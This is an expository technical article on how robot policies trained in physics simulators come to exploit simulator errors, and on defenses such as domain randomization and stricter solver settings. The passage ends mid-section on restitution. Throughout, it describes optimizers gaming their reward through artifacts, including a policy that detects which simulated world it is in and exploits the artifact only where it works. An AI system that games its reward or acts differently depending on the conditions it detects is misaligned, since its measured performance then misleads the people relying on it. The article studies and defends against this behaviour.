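# Randomized physics parameters and stricter solver settings as defenses against simulator exploitation

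## How a learned controller comes to depend on simulator errors

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move and push on one another. Robotics researchers use simulators to train controllers by trial and error. A learning algorithm tries out motions on a simulated robot, scores them with a reward, and adjusts the controller toward the motions that scored well. The resulting controller, called a *policy*, is a function, usually a neural network, that maps observations such as joint angles to actions such as motor commands. Running the policy on a physical machine is called *sim-to-real transfer*.

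Simulator exploitation occurs when a policy earns reward from the simulator's own errors. The simulator may add energy that no motor supplied, or resolve a contact so badly that it pushes a foot with a force that has no physical cause. Motion or force with no counterpart in real physics is an *artifact*. A policy is *artifact-dependent* if removing a particular artifact sharply reduces its reward. Engineers can counter this inside the physics engine, the part of the simulator that computes motion. They can randomize friction, mass, stiffness and timestep during training, take smaller timesteps, solve contacts more strictly, or train in several engines. Which of these helps depends on where the error comes from.

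Training on real hardware would avoid the problem, but it is impractical for most researchers. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous operation on a physical robot, which would wear down and fall during training. Nearly all locomotion research therefore starts in simulation.

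### One cycle of training

In mjlab, a training framework built on the physics engine MuJoCo, each cycle begins when the policy receives an observation and returns an action. The engine applies that action over several short time steps of fixed length. The framework then checks whether the episode is over (the robot may have fallen), computes the reward, and assembles the next observation.

In this loop, the *physics timestep* is the simulated time the engine advances in one update, and the *control interval* is the simulated time between two actions of the policy. In an example from mjlab's documentation, the physics timestep is 2 milliseconds and each action spans ten updates, so the control interval is 20 milliseconds and the policy acts 50 times a second. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) also uses a 50 Hz policy with its physics model of a four-legged robot, but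 the physics runs at 200 Hz, so each action spans four updates of 5 milliseconds. The physics timestep is shorter than the control interval to keep the simulation stable, according to Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_env*.

This distinction matters in any experiment on simulator settings because halving the physics timestep alone also halves the control interval, so either change could have caused any difference in the score. Doubling the number of physics updates per action as well gives finer physics while the policy reacts as often as before.

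MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter, part of the engine's documentation, lays out what happens within a single update. From the joint positions, the engine computes where every body is and which bodies touch. From the velocities it computes forces such as damping, and then it adds the forces of the motors. The *contact solver* finds the forces at contacts and joint limits, and the integrator uses the resulting accelerations to compute the state one timestep later. The equation behind all this is

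$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{\top} f$$

where $v$ holds the joint velocities and $\dot{v}$ their rates of change, $M$ is the inertia of the robot as its joints feel it, $c$ collects gravity and the Coriolis and centrifugal forces, $\tau$ is the applied force (motors included), and $f$ is the force from contacts and other constraints, which $J^{\top}$ converts into forces on the joints.

Everything except the contact forces $f$ follows directly from the current state and the action. These forces are harder to compute because the force at one contact depends on the forces at the others. Solvers typically refine an answer in repeated passes, stopping after a set number of *iterations* or once the remaining error drops below a *tolerance*. Solving for perfectly rigid contact with friction is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and MuJoCo's developers say many popular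 engines take poorly documented shortcuts. MuJoCo lets bodies sink into each other slightly, which makes the problem easier to solve. Its developers regard both the rigid and the soft model as approximations of reality.

At the end of each cycle, the framework computes the reward from the simulated state alone. No step compares that state with a real robot, so a meter gained from a spurious impulse earns the same reward as a meter gained by pushing off the ground. The policy adapts to whatever rules the loop applies, including small quirks of the code. In mjlab, for instance, the reward uses body positions that lag one physics timestep behind the joint angles. The developers accept this lag because it is tiny and constant, so the policy can adjust to it during training. A policy can adjust to a consistent physics error in the same way, and it may then fail on a real robot, where that error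 is absent.

### Why an optimizer finds errors that users miss

A small piece of notation helps here. Let $J(\pi)$ be the score that policy $\pi$ would earn in reality and $e(\pi)$ the amount that simulator errors add or subtract, so that the simulated score is

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi).$$

For most policies $e$ may be close to zero, so someone who tries a few ordinary motions will correctly conclude that the simulator is accurate for ordinary motions. But a learning algorithm compares thousands of candidates and keeps those with the highest $\hat{J}$, which can come from a large $J$ or a large $e$. If a large $e$ is easier to reach, the search ends up where the simulator is least accurate.

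*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), traces the idea to a 2010 hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena. The review also reports a related formal result. A policy optimized on a limited set of simulated worlds performs better in those worlds, on average, than in a new world from the same distribution, and this optimistic bias shrinks as the number of worlds grows. The result covers only differences among the worlds, so adding more of them does not reduce an error that they all share.

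In the classic demonstration, from 1994, computer graphics researcher Karl Sims used simulated evolution to design virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. In a typical run, the best fifth of 300 creatures reproduced with mutations in each of 50 to 100 generations, so the simulator scored more than ten thousand bodies. Evolutionary selection differs from the reinforcement learning used in current robotics, but both push toward a high simulated score.

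*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand accounts with Sims among its co-authors, describes simulated creatures that were scored on swimming speed. The simulator at first used Euler's method, the simplest integrator, which extends the current rate of change in a straight line across the whole timestep. This worked well for typical motion, but integration errors could accumulate when motion was faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which produced free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A person designing a swimmer by hand would have had little reason to try that motion, and so little chance of noticing the fault.

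Sims's jumpers got their height from a different fault, in the code that detected and resolved collisions. When a creature brought corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, an error threw it into the air. Patching the faults ended the exploits, and the creatures then evolved many physically valid ways of moving. Sims's finished system used a more accurate integrator, which estimated its error and adjusted the step size accordingly.

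Repairing a simulator does not always work. Lehman and colleagues also describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, in which evolution placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched their energy model to forbid this, but the next run exploited another gap and violated another physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. A patch removes one source of $e(\pi)$, and the search then moves to the largest source that remains. Sims's repairs may have worked because his simulator had few such sources left.

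The optimizer can even influence the simulator's numerical settings. In a later study of soft robots, Cheney and colleagues used a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer timesteps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells. The resulting long timesteps let the lowest cells sink into the ground before the engine registered a collision, and the engine then pushed them out with an upward force. The energy this added made the robots vibrate and drift quickly along. Cheney's group raised the minimum body size, added damping at the ground, and changed the timestep rule.

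Some strange results from the same experiments involve no simulator error. When Sims first rewarded speed over land, evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. The simulator modeled these falls correctly, so more accurate physics would have rewarded them just as much. The fault was in the reward, and Sims corrected the test by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

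### Parameter, numerical and structural errors

Muratore and colleagues name three causes of the gap between simulation and reality: inaccurate parameter estimates, numerical integration in discrete steps, and physical phenomena that the model omits. Broadened somewhat, these are the kinds of error that matter for choosing a defense.

A *parameter error* is a wrong value for a physical quantity in an otherwise adequate model. For example, *SKooP* (2026), a study of legged locomotion, trained its policies in Isaac Gym, a simulator that sets the inertia of the motors' rotors to zero by default, although real rotors resist changes in speed. The zero value caused no visible problems in Isaac Gym, but it made the robot fail in MuJoCo, so the MuJoCo tests used 0.005 kg m².

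*Numerical error* shrinks as the timestep gets smaller or as the solver runs closer to convergence. Sims's swimmers gained energy from this kind of error in Euler's method. The equations of motion were correct, but the computer solved them too coarsely.

*Structural error* comes from the engine's equations, geometry or code, and remains however finely the engine solves them. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces one such error to a single constant. In robot-arm benchmarks where a policy puts an object into a container, the simulator often threw the object out again. In one episode, a can just released inside a basket went from 0.2 to 22 meters per second within one physics timestep, with no part of the robot touching it. That benchmark's version of the PhysX engine discards triangles below a fixed size limit when it computes the distance between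 two shapes, and small pieces of a thin basket wall fall below the limit. The engine then computed an overlap of about two centimeters between can and wall, although the pieces involved were typically 15 millimeters apart, and the solver removed this false overlap at once. With the smaller limit of a later PhysX release, all 20 false contacts that the team recomputed disappeared.

The same team ran a stress test that shows why the classification is useful. They placed the can in its basket at 300 resting poses, with no robot present, and the engine ejected it in 91 percent of them. Making the can ten times heavier, which is a parameter change, only lowered the figure to 90 percent. Raising the solver's two iteration counts from 10 and 1 to 32 and 8 also gave 90 percent, and the can came out about twice as fast because the stricter solver removed the false overlap more thoroughly.

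Each defense therefore has its own target:

| Kind of error | Defense aimed at it |
|---|---|
| Parameter | *Dynamics randomization*: drawing physics parameters at random during training, so that the policy meets many versions of the simulator |
| Numerical | Smaller physics timesteps, more solver iterations, tighter tolerances |
| Structural | Training or testing in a second engine that does not share the fault, or repairing the code |

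These categories overlap slightly. Jakobi argued in 1997 that randomization may also discourage reliance on features that a simulator gets wrong altogether. Parameter values can also make numerical error worse. Muratore and colleagues point out that very low masses produce equations that a simple integrator handles badly, so a carelessly chosen randomization range can create new artifacts.

### Why failure on a real robot is weak evidence of exploitation

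A policy that walks well in simulation but falls over on the robot may have exploited simulator errors, but the failure could have many other causes. Muratore and colleagues give friction as an example of ordinary mismatch. Simulations often underestimate it, so the policy's motor commands may be too weak to get the real robot moving. Such a policy learned a sensible way to move a robot with less friction than the real one, and gained nothing from a simulator artifact.

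For legged robots, *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes failed transfer mostly to motor behavior and communication delays, and also to inaccurate ground contact. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists other causes that lower the real robot's score even when the simulated physics is accurate. Real sensor readings may differ from simulated ones. The robot may meet objects or starting positions that training never covered. The simulated test of success may be too lenient, for example by accepting a part that has reached the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture.

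A low correlation between simulated and real performance across many policies does not settle whether the agent exploited the simulator. Muratore and colleagues, who describe this measure, read a low correlation as a sign of exploitation, which seems too hasty. A depth camera that drops out on shiny surfaces would also lower the correlation, because it would hurt some policies more than others.

The direct test for dependence on a suspected artifact is to remove it from the simulation, change nothing else, and run the policy again. A sharp drop in reward means the policy depends on the artifact. If the reward holds and the real robot still falls, the cause lies elsewhere. For simulated training data, the Shanghai team recommend a low-effort version of this test: replaying a sample of successful motions with a smaller timestep, tighter tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discarding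 those that no longer succeed.

A *sim-to-sim test* runs a trained policy in a different simulator, or in the same one with different settings. Switching the whole engine changes so much at once that the cause of any difference in behavior is hard to isolate. When the *SKooP* policies moved from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo with the nonzero rotor inertia, they completed the reported tests without failing but followed turning commands less accurately. This result shows that the two simulators differ, but it doesn't identify a specific artifact.

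Replaying a fixed list of recorded actions under new settings can fail even if the original motion did not depend on an artifact. Contact amplifies tiny differences, as described in MuJoCo's documentation, and this is true of every rigid-body simulator and of the physical world. A foot may land a millimeter away, and a fixed list of actions cannot correct for it. A fairer test lets the policy observe and react under the new settings, and compares average reward over many episodes.

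## Why random variation discourages reliance on artifacts

An engineer has to find an artifact before removing it from a simulator, but random variation can reduce a policy's reliance on artifacts that nobody has found. If exploiting an artifact increases reward in some versions of the simulator and fails in others, a policy that relies on it gets a mediocre average reward, and training should favor a policy that doesn't. This argument dates from the 1990s, and its original form is stricter than the practice that developed from it.

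### Jakobi's two conditions

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, asked which parts of a simulator must be accurate for controllers developed in it to work on a real robot. The controllers were small neural networks produced by simulated evolution. Each controller was scored by its average over several independent trials, which correspond to episodes in reinforcement learning.

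Jakobi argued that a simulator has to be accurate only in the parts a controller relies on. The *base set* is the interactions between robot and world that the designer chooses to model, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. The parts of the simulator that model them are its *base set aspects*. To make the program run, the designer also has to fill gaps with arbitrary values and processes. These *implementation aspects* have no basis in reality, but a controller can come to depend on them anyway. For example, a real sensor might return some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The simulator has to return a particular number, and might return 7 every time. The range belongs to the base set, and the constant 7 is an implementation aspect.

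Artifacts fall among the implementation aspects, whereas a parameter error, such as a wrong friction value, is an inaccuracy in a base set aspect.

A controller will transfer, Jakobi argued, if it meets two conditions. It must be *base set exclusive*, meaning that it depends on base set aspects alone, and *base set robust*, meaning that it tolerates the inaccuracies in them. The method for producing such controllers has three steps:

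1. The designer chooses a base set that is sufficient for the task and builds a simulator around it.
2. The simulator varies every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so widely that no controller can score well reliably while depending on one.
3. The simulator also varies every base set aspect from trial to trial, by enough to cover its likely error but not so much that no good controller evolves.

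With simulators built this way, Jakobi hypothesized, "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete they are".

Jakobi tested this on deliberately crude simulators. In one task, a Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 centimeters across, passed a light on one side of a corridor and then had to turn toward that side at a T-junction. The simulator, roughly 300 lines of code, had no junction. When the robot reached the end of a straight corridor, the simulator moved it to the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where a real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore randomized the sensor readings from that stretch of wall, setting them to their maximum in some simulated trials and making them low or completely random in others. The evolved controller solved the real maze in all 60 trials. Twenty of these used a corridor 11 centimeters wide, narrower than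 the simulated ones, which were 13 to 23 centimeters wide.

A second robot had to steer by camera toward a white triangle and away from a white square, under lights that flickered at different frequencies. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. Controllers that other researchers had evolved on the physical robot were about 80 percent reliable in steady light and failed completely under the flickering lights.

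These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much the second step contributed, because Jakobi did not report results for the same tasks with the implementation aspects held fixed. Both simulators were small enough for one person to list their arbitrary choices, yet Jakobi still considered finding those choices the hardest part of the second step. Nobody has such a list for a general physics engine with a contact solver.

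Dynamics randomization, as roboticists now practice it, mostly carries out the third step. It makes an artifact unreliable only if changing mass, friction or another modeled quantity happens to change the artifact too.

### Noise that is always present

Adding noise at every moment of the simulation might seem an easy way to make it unreliable. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), found that controllers can learn to use such noise. They evolved controllers for the Khepera in a simulator whose sensors and motors had no noise, as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, or double that amount. They made five evolutionary runs at each noise level for each of two tasks. Then they ran the evolved controllers on the real robot and scored, out of ten, how closely its behavior matched the simulation:

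| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers assigned the scores by eye, and five runs per cell is few, so the individual failures are more informative than the averages.

One controller from the noiseless simulator circled the room by making exact ninety-degree turns. The real robot's turns were never exact, and because the controller was blind on one side, the robot drifted off its circuit and hit things.

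A light-seeking controller from the double-noise simulator failed for the opposite reason. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received barely enough light to register, and only the simulator's excess noise occasionally pushed both readings high enough at once to drive the robot forward. On the real robot, with half the noise, the controller jittered from side to side, crept toward the lamp, and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

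Noise that the simulator draws afresh at every moment has the same statistics in every trial, so a controller can rely on it as a constant feature of the world, as the light seeker did. Jakobi concluded that the variation has to occur between trials. Sensors and motors should still be noisy within a trial, at about the real-world level, but that level should change from one trial to the next.

The same reasoning applies to physics errors. An integrator that adds a little energy at every step does so in every episode, even when random pushes are applied. Random variation discourages a policy from relying on that extra energy only if the energy gain disappears in some episodes and not in others.

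Most current work draws new parameters at the start of each episode, though Muratore and colleagues note in their review that this choice lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. They also give a practical reason not to redraw parameters at every step. If the simulator resized the cubes in a standing stack, they would lose contact or overlap, and the correction would create movement that no force had caused.

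Papers differ in how often they randomize physics parameters. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) redraws the properties of the robot and its surroundings at each reset, and also applies a random impulse to the robot every five seconds. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) redraws the actuator delay at each reset, but draws friction and the torso's center of mass only once, at startup. A single draw still provides variation if many copies of the robot train in parallel with different values, because they all update the same policy. With only one copy, the policy would train with the same friction value throughout.

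### Expected return over many simulators

In reinforcement learning, Jakobi's average over trials becomes an average over a distribution of simulators. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck this way. At the start of each episode they drew a set of dynamics parameters, and they kept most of them fixed until the episode ended. Write $\xi$ for the parameters, $p(\xi)$ for the distribution they come from, and $\hat{J}(\pi, \xi)$ for the score of policy $\pi$ in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. Training then looks for

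$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[\hat{J}(\pi, \xi)\big].$$

Splitting the simulated score as before, but with an error $e(\pi, \xi)$ that now depends on the parameters as well, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\hat{J}(\pi, \xi)\big] = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[e(\pi, \xi)\big].$$

Randomization replaces the error of one simulator with the average error of many, so errors that help the policy in some simulators and hurt it in others partly cancel. Averaging does not reduce an error that helps by the same amount in all of them.

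Averaging over simulators discourages an exploit only if the exploit fails in enough of them. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 10 in simulators where it works and 0 in other simulators and on a real robot, while a gait that uses only real physics earns 6 in every simulator. If the exploit works in a fraction $q$ of the simulators, its average reward is $10q$. A policy that must commit to one or the other does better in training with the exploit if $10q > 6$, meaning the exploit works in more than 60 percent of simulators. Below 60 percent, the policy does better with the gait.

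### Simulation optimization bias

The 60 percent threshold assumes that training averages over the whole distribution. In practice, training uses a finite sample of simulators, which may happen to favor the exploit. This causes the optimistic bias mentioned earlier. *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* (Muratore, Treede and colleagues, 2018) introduced this effect to robot learning as *simulation optimization bias*, taking the idea from earlier work on optimization under uncertainty.

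Let $\hat{J}_n(\pi)$ be the average score of a policy over $n$ sampled simulators. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi} \hat{J}_n(\pi)\Big] \;\geq\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\hat{J}(\pi, \xi)\big].$$

The left side is the training score averaged over possible samples, and the right side is the best score any policy can achieve over the whole distribution. The optimistic bias is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. The inequality holds because the best policy over the whole distribution is always among the candidates, so the policy selected on any given sample must score at least as well on that sample, and sometimes it scores better by luck.

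The formula that the 2018 paper gives under this name measures the resulting loss. For a trained policy $\pi_c$ it is

$$G(\pi_c) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\hat{J}(\pi, \xi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\hat{J}(\pi_c, \xi)\big] \;\geq\; 0,$$

the shortfall of $\pi_c$ against the best policy for the full distribution.

If the exploit in the example works in exactly half of all simulators, its true average is 5, and the honest gait is better. But if training uses only three simulators, the exploit has an even chance of working in at least two of them. When it does, it averages 6.7 or 10 on the sample, so training selects it. Over all possible samples, the selected policy's training score averages 6.75, although no policy that commits to a behavior in advance can average more than 6 over the full distribution. The selected policies average only 5.5 over that distribution. With 30 simulators,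 training selects the exploit in only about one sample in ten, and the average training score exceeds 6 by about 0.06 instead of 0.75.

Computing $G$ directly would require knowing the best policy, so Muratore and colleagues estimate an upper limit instead. They train a candidate policy on one sample of simulators, then use it as the starting point for several reference policies, each trained on a fresh sample. They run the candidate and each reference policy in the simulators that reference was trained on, from identical starting states, and record how far the candidate falls short. Training stops if a statistical upper bound on the average shortfall is small enough, and otherwise starts again with more simulators.

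This procedure detects a policy that does well only on the particular simulators sampled for its training, but it would miss an exploit that works in every simulator. The reference policies would start from that exploit and not improve on it, so the measured shortfall would be about zero, even if the policy scored 10 in simulation and 0 on the robot.

### The artifact must be absent from some simulators

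For the same reason, proofs that randomization works have to assume something about the set of simulators. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models training as a series of episodes, each in a simulator drawn at random from a set. It bounds the gap between the trained policy's reward in reality and the reward the best possible policy would get there. Over a task of $H$ steps, this gap could be as large as $H$. The paper proves that with randomization the gap grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{H}$ under suitable conditions, and no faster than roughly $\log^3 H$ if the set is finite and its simulators are distinct enough to tell apart.

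The proof assumes that the set of simulators includes reality. If every simulator in the set contains an artifact, that assumption is false and the guarantee does not apply. For example, the PhysX engine threw the can out of its basket, and increasing the can's mass tenfold made almost no difference. A policy trained over that range of masses would have met the same fault throughout.

Drawing from a very wide set of simulators weakens the theoretical guarantee. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, point out that the bound for uniform randomization worsens with roughly the cube of the number of candidate simulators. They study an alternative that fits the distribution of parameters to recordings from the real robot. As the recordings accumulate, the fitted distribution converges on the true parameter values and its spread shrinks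 to zero, provided again that reality is among the candidates.

When a robot's parameters are measured very precisely, the spread used in randomization can shrink close to zero. This is ideal for parameter error, but it removes the protection against artifacts. The policy is then in effect training in a single simulator, and an artifact that occurs at those parameter values occurs in every episode. A team that identifies its robot's mass and friction very precisely may therefore still want some extra variation to guard against errors that the measurements do not cover.

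### The exploit must fail often enough

The 60 percent threshold came from the particular payoffs in the example. In general, let the exploit earn $x$ where it works and $f$ where it fails, and let the honest gait earn $h$, with $f < h < x$. The exploit loses once it works in less than a fraction

$$q^{*} = \frac{h - f}{x - f}$$

of the simulators. The threshold moves a long way with the payoffs:

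| Exploit works | Exploit fails | Honest gait | Exploit loses below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| 10 | −10 | 6 | 80% |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 33% |
| 60 | 0 | 6 | 10% |

An exploit that makes the robot fall when it fails is relatively easy to discourage, especially if the reward penalizes falls. An exploit that only adds a little speed to an otherwise sound gait is harder to discourage, because the policy loses little reward in simulators where the exploit has no effect. Artifacts that create energy can increase the reward so much when they work that the policy still learns to use them, even if they fail in most simulators.

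Jakobi wanted controllers that score well on every trial, which is a stricter standard than a high average. The randomized objective measures only the average, so a rare, very high score can outweigh many failures. Some researchers have changed the objective partly for this reason. The review by Muratore and colleagues describes work by Rajeswaran and colleagues that optimizes a lower quantile of the score, which amounts to judging a policy by its poor results. If training maximized the tenth percentile, an exploit that scored zero in more than a tenth of simulators would be rated zero, however well it scored in the rest.

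The threshold also compares behaviors that the robot has fully learned. Early in training, the robot may not have a legitimate gait that earns 6. If its best alternative is a stumble that earns 2, an exploit that works in 30 percent of simulators earns 3 on average and looks like an improvement. Training may then keep refining the exploit and never discover the better gait. The proof by Chen and colleagues does not address this problem because it assumes that training finds the best policy overall.

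### The policy must not recognize where the exploit works

So far the policy has had to commit to one behavior. A policy that can tell which kind of simulator it is in does not have to. It can use the exploit where it works and walk honestly elsewhere, for an average of

$$10q + 6(1 - q) = 6 + 4q.$$

At $q = 0.3$, the combined policy earns 7.2 on average. The exploit is now part of the best available policy, even though it would have earned only 3 as a fixed strategy. If testing whether the exploit works reduces the reward by $c$, the combination is still worthwhile whenever $c < 4q$. When the test reduces the reward by 0.2, the exploit remains useful until it works in fewer than 5 percent of simulators, compared with the earlier threshold of 60 percent.

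Recurrent networks carry a memory from one step to the next, which lets a policy recognize which simulated world it is in. Peng and colleagues chose one so that the policy could infer the arm's dynamics from its recent motion. Under the assumptions of Chen and colleagues, the best policy for the randomized objective generally depends on its history. Ideally, it identifies its world within a few steps and then behaves as well as that world allows, which includes using an artifact if the world contains one.

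When parameters vary only between episodes, a policy with memory can more easily test for an artifact at the start and use the result for the rest of the episode. Redrawing the parameters at every step would make the test useless, but it would also bring back the constant noise that the light seeker learned to use. Removing the policy's memory doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a foot has just bounced off the ground at an impossible speed, the current joint velocities already show that the artifact is available.

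On the real robot, a policy that checks whether the exploit works is less harmful than one that relies on it blindly. If the policy correctly detects that the exploit does not work, it falls back on the honest gait and earns 6, minus the reward lost to the test. But it may misjudge a world unlike any it trained in, or the test itself may do damage. Chen and colleagues' guarantee requires that the agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. Without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$. A robot that tests for an artifact with a violent kick and falls may be unable to try again.

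Jakobi recognized that the instances of an implementation aspect might always have something in common that a controller could use. The method assumes that if an aspect is unreliable enough, a controller that ignores it is much easier to find than one that works out how to use it. The maze experiment gives this some support, since its controllers had memory, which they needed to remember the light, and still transferred. But they typically had ten neurons, and a large recurrent network trained on far more data has a better chance of learning how to use the unreliable aspect.

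An average score can hide the difference between these policies, so it helps to split the score by simulator. In the example, a policy that never exploits the artifact scores 6 everywhere. A policy that always exploits it scores 10 in simulators where the artifact works and 0 in the others, and one that exploits it only where it works scores 10 and 6. A sudden jump in score at some parameter value is therefore a reason to watch what the robot does on either side of that value. Some jumps are genuine, since a foot that slips at low friction may hold firmly when friction is slightly higher.

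## What is randomized and which errors each parameter reaches

A randomized parameter disturbs different artifacts depending on where it enters the engine's calculations. Most of the parameters that researchers vary affect specific terms in the equation of motion, $M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{\top} f$. Mass and inertia determine $M$ and much of $c$. Motor gains and joint damping determine $\tau$. Friction, restitution and contact stiffness determine the contact forces $f$. The physics timestep is outside the equation and sets how far the engine advances the simulation before evaluating the equation again.

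### Where sampling enters the training loop

Researchers draw parameters at up to three points: when they create the simulated copies of the robot (startup), when an episode begins (reset), and during the episode. In outline:

```
for env in environments:                       # startup
    env.friction, env.restitution, env.mass = draw(startup_ranges)

repeat until training ends:
    for env in environments:
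        if env is new or its episode is over:  # reset
            env.reset()
            env.motor_gains = draw(gain_ranges)
            env.contact_stiffness = draw(stiffness_range)
            env.dt, env.updates = choose((1 ms, 20), (2 ms, 10), (4 ms, 5))
        obs = env.observe() + noise()          # every action
        action = policy(obs)
        repeat env.updates times:
            env.advance(action, env.dt)
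        store(obs, action, env.reward())
    improve policy from the stored data
```

The lines for contact stiffness and timestep are rare in practice. The timestep line pairs each timestep with the number of updates needed to keep the control interval at 20 milliseconds.

The policy usually does not receive the sampled parameter values. Peng and colleagues gave them to the value function, a second network that estimates future reward during training and is not used on the real robot.

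Recipes differ in when they draw each parameter. *LocoWM* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot with wheels, draws mass, friction and restitution at startup and motor gains at each reset. *GOTT* (2026), a recipe for robot hands, redraws every physics parameter at each reset. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) draws joint stiffness and damping once for each simulated copy and keeps them throughout training. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) redraws its parameters every six to eight seconds.

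When parameters are randomized depends partly on the engine. The Genesis documentation page *Domain Randomization* advises users to randomize physics once, after building the scene. According to NVIDIA's *Domain Randomization for RL*, a 2023 version of Isaac Sim allows changes to an object's scale or density only at startup.

### What current recipes vary

Twelve recipes from 2025 and 2026 give a rough picture. Besides *LocoWM* and *GOTT*, they are:

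- for handling objects, *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026);
- for robots on four legs or on wheeled legs, *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) and *CTBC* (2025);
- for humanoids, *SwingBot* (2026), *SSR* (2026), *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), *BeamDojo* (2025), Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy*, *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories*, and the baseline in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*.

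| Parameter | Recipes that list it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Friction at contacts | 12 |
| Mass of the robot, its load or an object | 11 |
| Motor gains or motor strength | 11 |
| Restitution | 6 |
| Contact stiffness or damping | 0 |
| Physics timestep | 0 |

Twelve papers are a small sample, and other groups may well vary the last two. Still, these recipes leave out the parameters most closely tied to numerical error.

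Three of the recipes use these ranges, where × marks a factor applied to the nominal value:

| Parameter | *LocoWM* | *GOTT* | *From Generated Human Videos* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | feet: static 0.5–1.0, dynamic 0.5–0.8 | objects 0.5–1.5, robot 0.5–2.0 | ground 0.4–1.25 |
| Restitution | 0–0.5 | objects 0–0.1, robot 0.1–0.5 | not listed |
| Mass | base −1 to +2 kg | objects ×0.5–3.0 | links ×0.7–1.3 |
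| Inertia | ×0.5–1.5 | not listed separately | not listed separately |
| Motor position gain | ×0.8–1.2 | ×0.5–2.0 | ×0.75–1.25 |
| Motor damping gain | ×0.8–1.2 | ×0.3–3.0 | ×0.75–1.25 |
| Contact stiffness | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Physics timestep | fixed at 5 ms | not listed | not listed |

### Friction

Simulators usually limit the sideways force at a contact to a multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together:

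$$|f_t| \leq \mu f_n.$$

Changing the friction coefficient $\mu$ affects when a foot or fingertip starts to slip. Many engines use a static coefficient for surfaces at rest and a dynamic one for sliding surfaces.

The humanoid recipes in *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026), *Pro-HOI* (2026), *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* and the fall-recovery paper among the twelve all use the same ranges, 0.3–1.6 for static friction and 0.3–1.2 for dynamic friction. This suggests that groups take ranges from shared code more often than they base them on measurements of their own floors. If the code draws the two values independently, dynamic friction exceeds static friction in about 35 percent of draws, although the reverse is true of most materials.

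Friction randomization affects artifacts that depend on grip. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes one in an earlier recipe called OmniReset, which gave a gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100. Any grasp that pressed on an object, however implausible, held it frozen between the pads. Lowering the coefficient removed these grasps. But policies trained from scratch at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 did not learn stably, so the team settled on a fixed value of 2.

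Randomizing the object's friction between 0.5 and 1.5 would have had no effect on this artifact, because the simulator used the larger of the two surfaces' friction coefficients at each contact, and the pads' coefficient was 100. Randomization has to lower the pads' coefficient far enough, in enough episodes, for the bad grasps to slip.

Changing the friction coefficient $\mu$ has little effect on artifacts in the pressing force $f_n$. If the engine wrongly pushes a foot straight up off the floor, a different $\mu$ changes the accompanying sideways force, but the upward push remains.

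### Restitution

The coefficient of restitution $e$ sets how fast two bodies separate after an impact, relative to how fast they approached:

$$v_n^{+} = -e\, v_n^{-}.$$

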